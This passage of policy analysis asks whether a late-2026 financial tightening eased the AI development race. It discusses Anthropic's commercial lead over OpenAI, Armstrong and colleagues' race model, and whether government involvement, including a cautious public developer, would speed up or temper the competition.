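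The tightening of late 2026 also made few changes that should ease the race. No frontier developer closed, and OpenAI only modestly lowered the valuation it was seeking, so the expected prize remained enormous. The largest change was Anthropic pulling ahead of OpenAI financially. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider lead makes the leader safer, but a commercial lead isn't the same as a lead in capability. Anthropic's commercial lead also gives OpenAI a reason to hurry, though the evidence from GPT-6.2 doesn't show that it did.

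Governments could keep the race going even if investors withdrew. Officials who see AI as a contest with China might subsidize developers or buy more of their services. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve outcomes in some circumstances, and UChicago Harris explains that it could encourage private competitors to take more care. A bust would make a public project cheaper, since chips and researchers would be easier to get. A government that mainly wanted to beat a foreign rival, though, would have much the same reason to hurry as a company.
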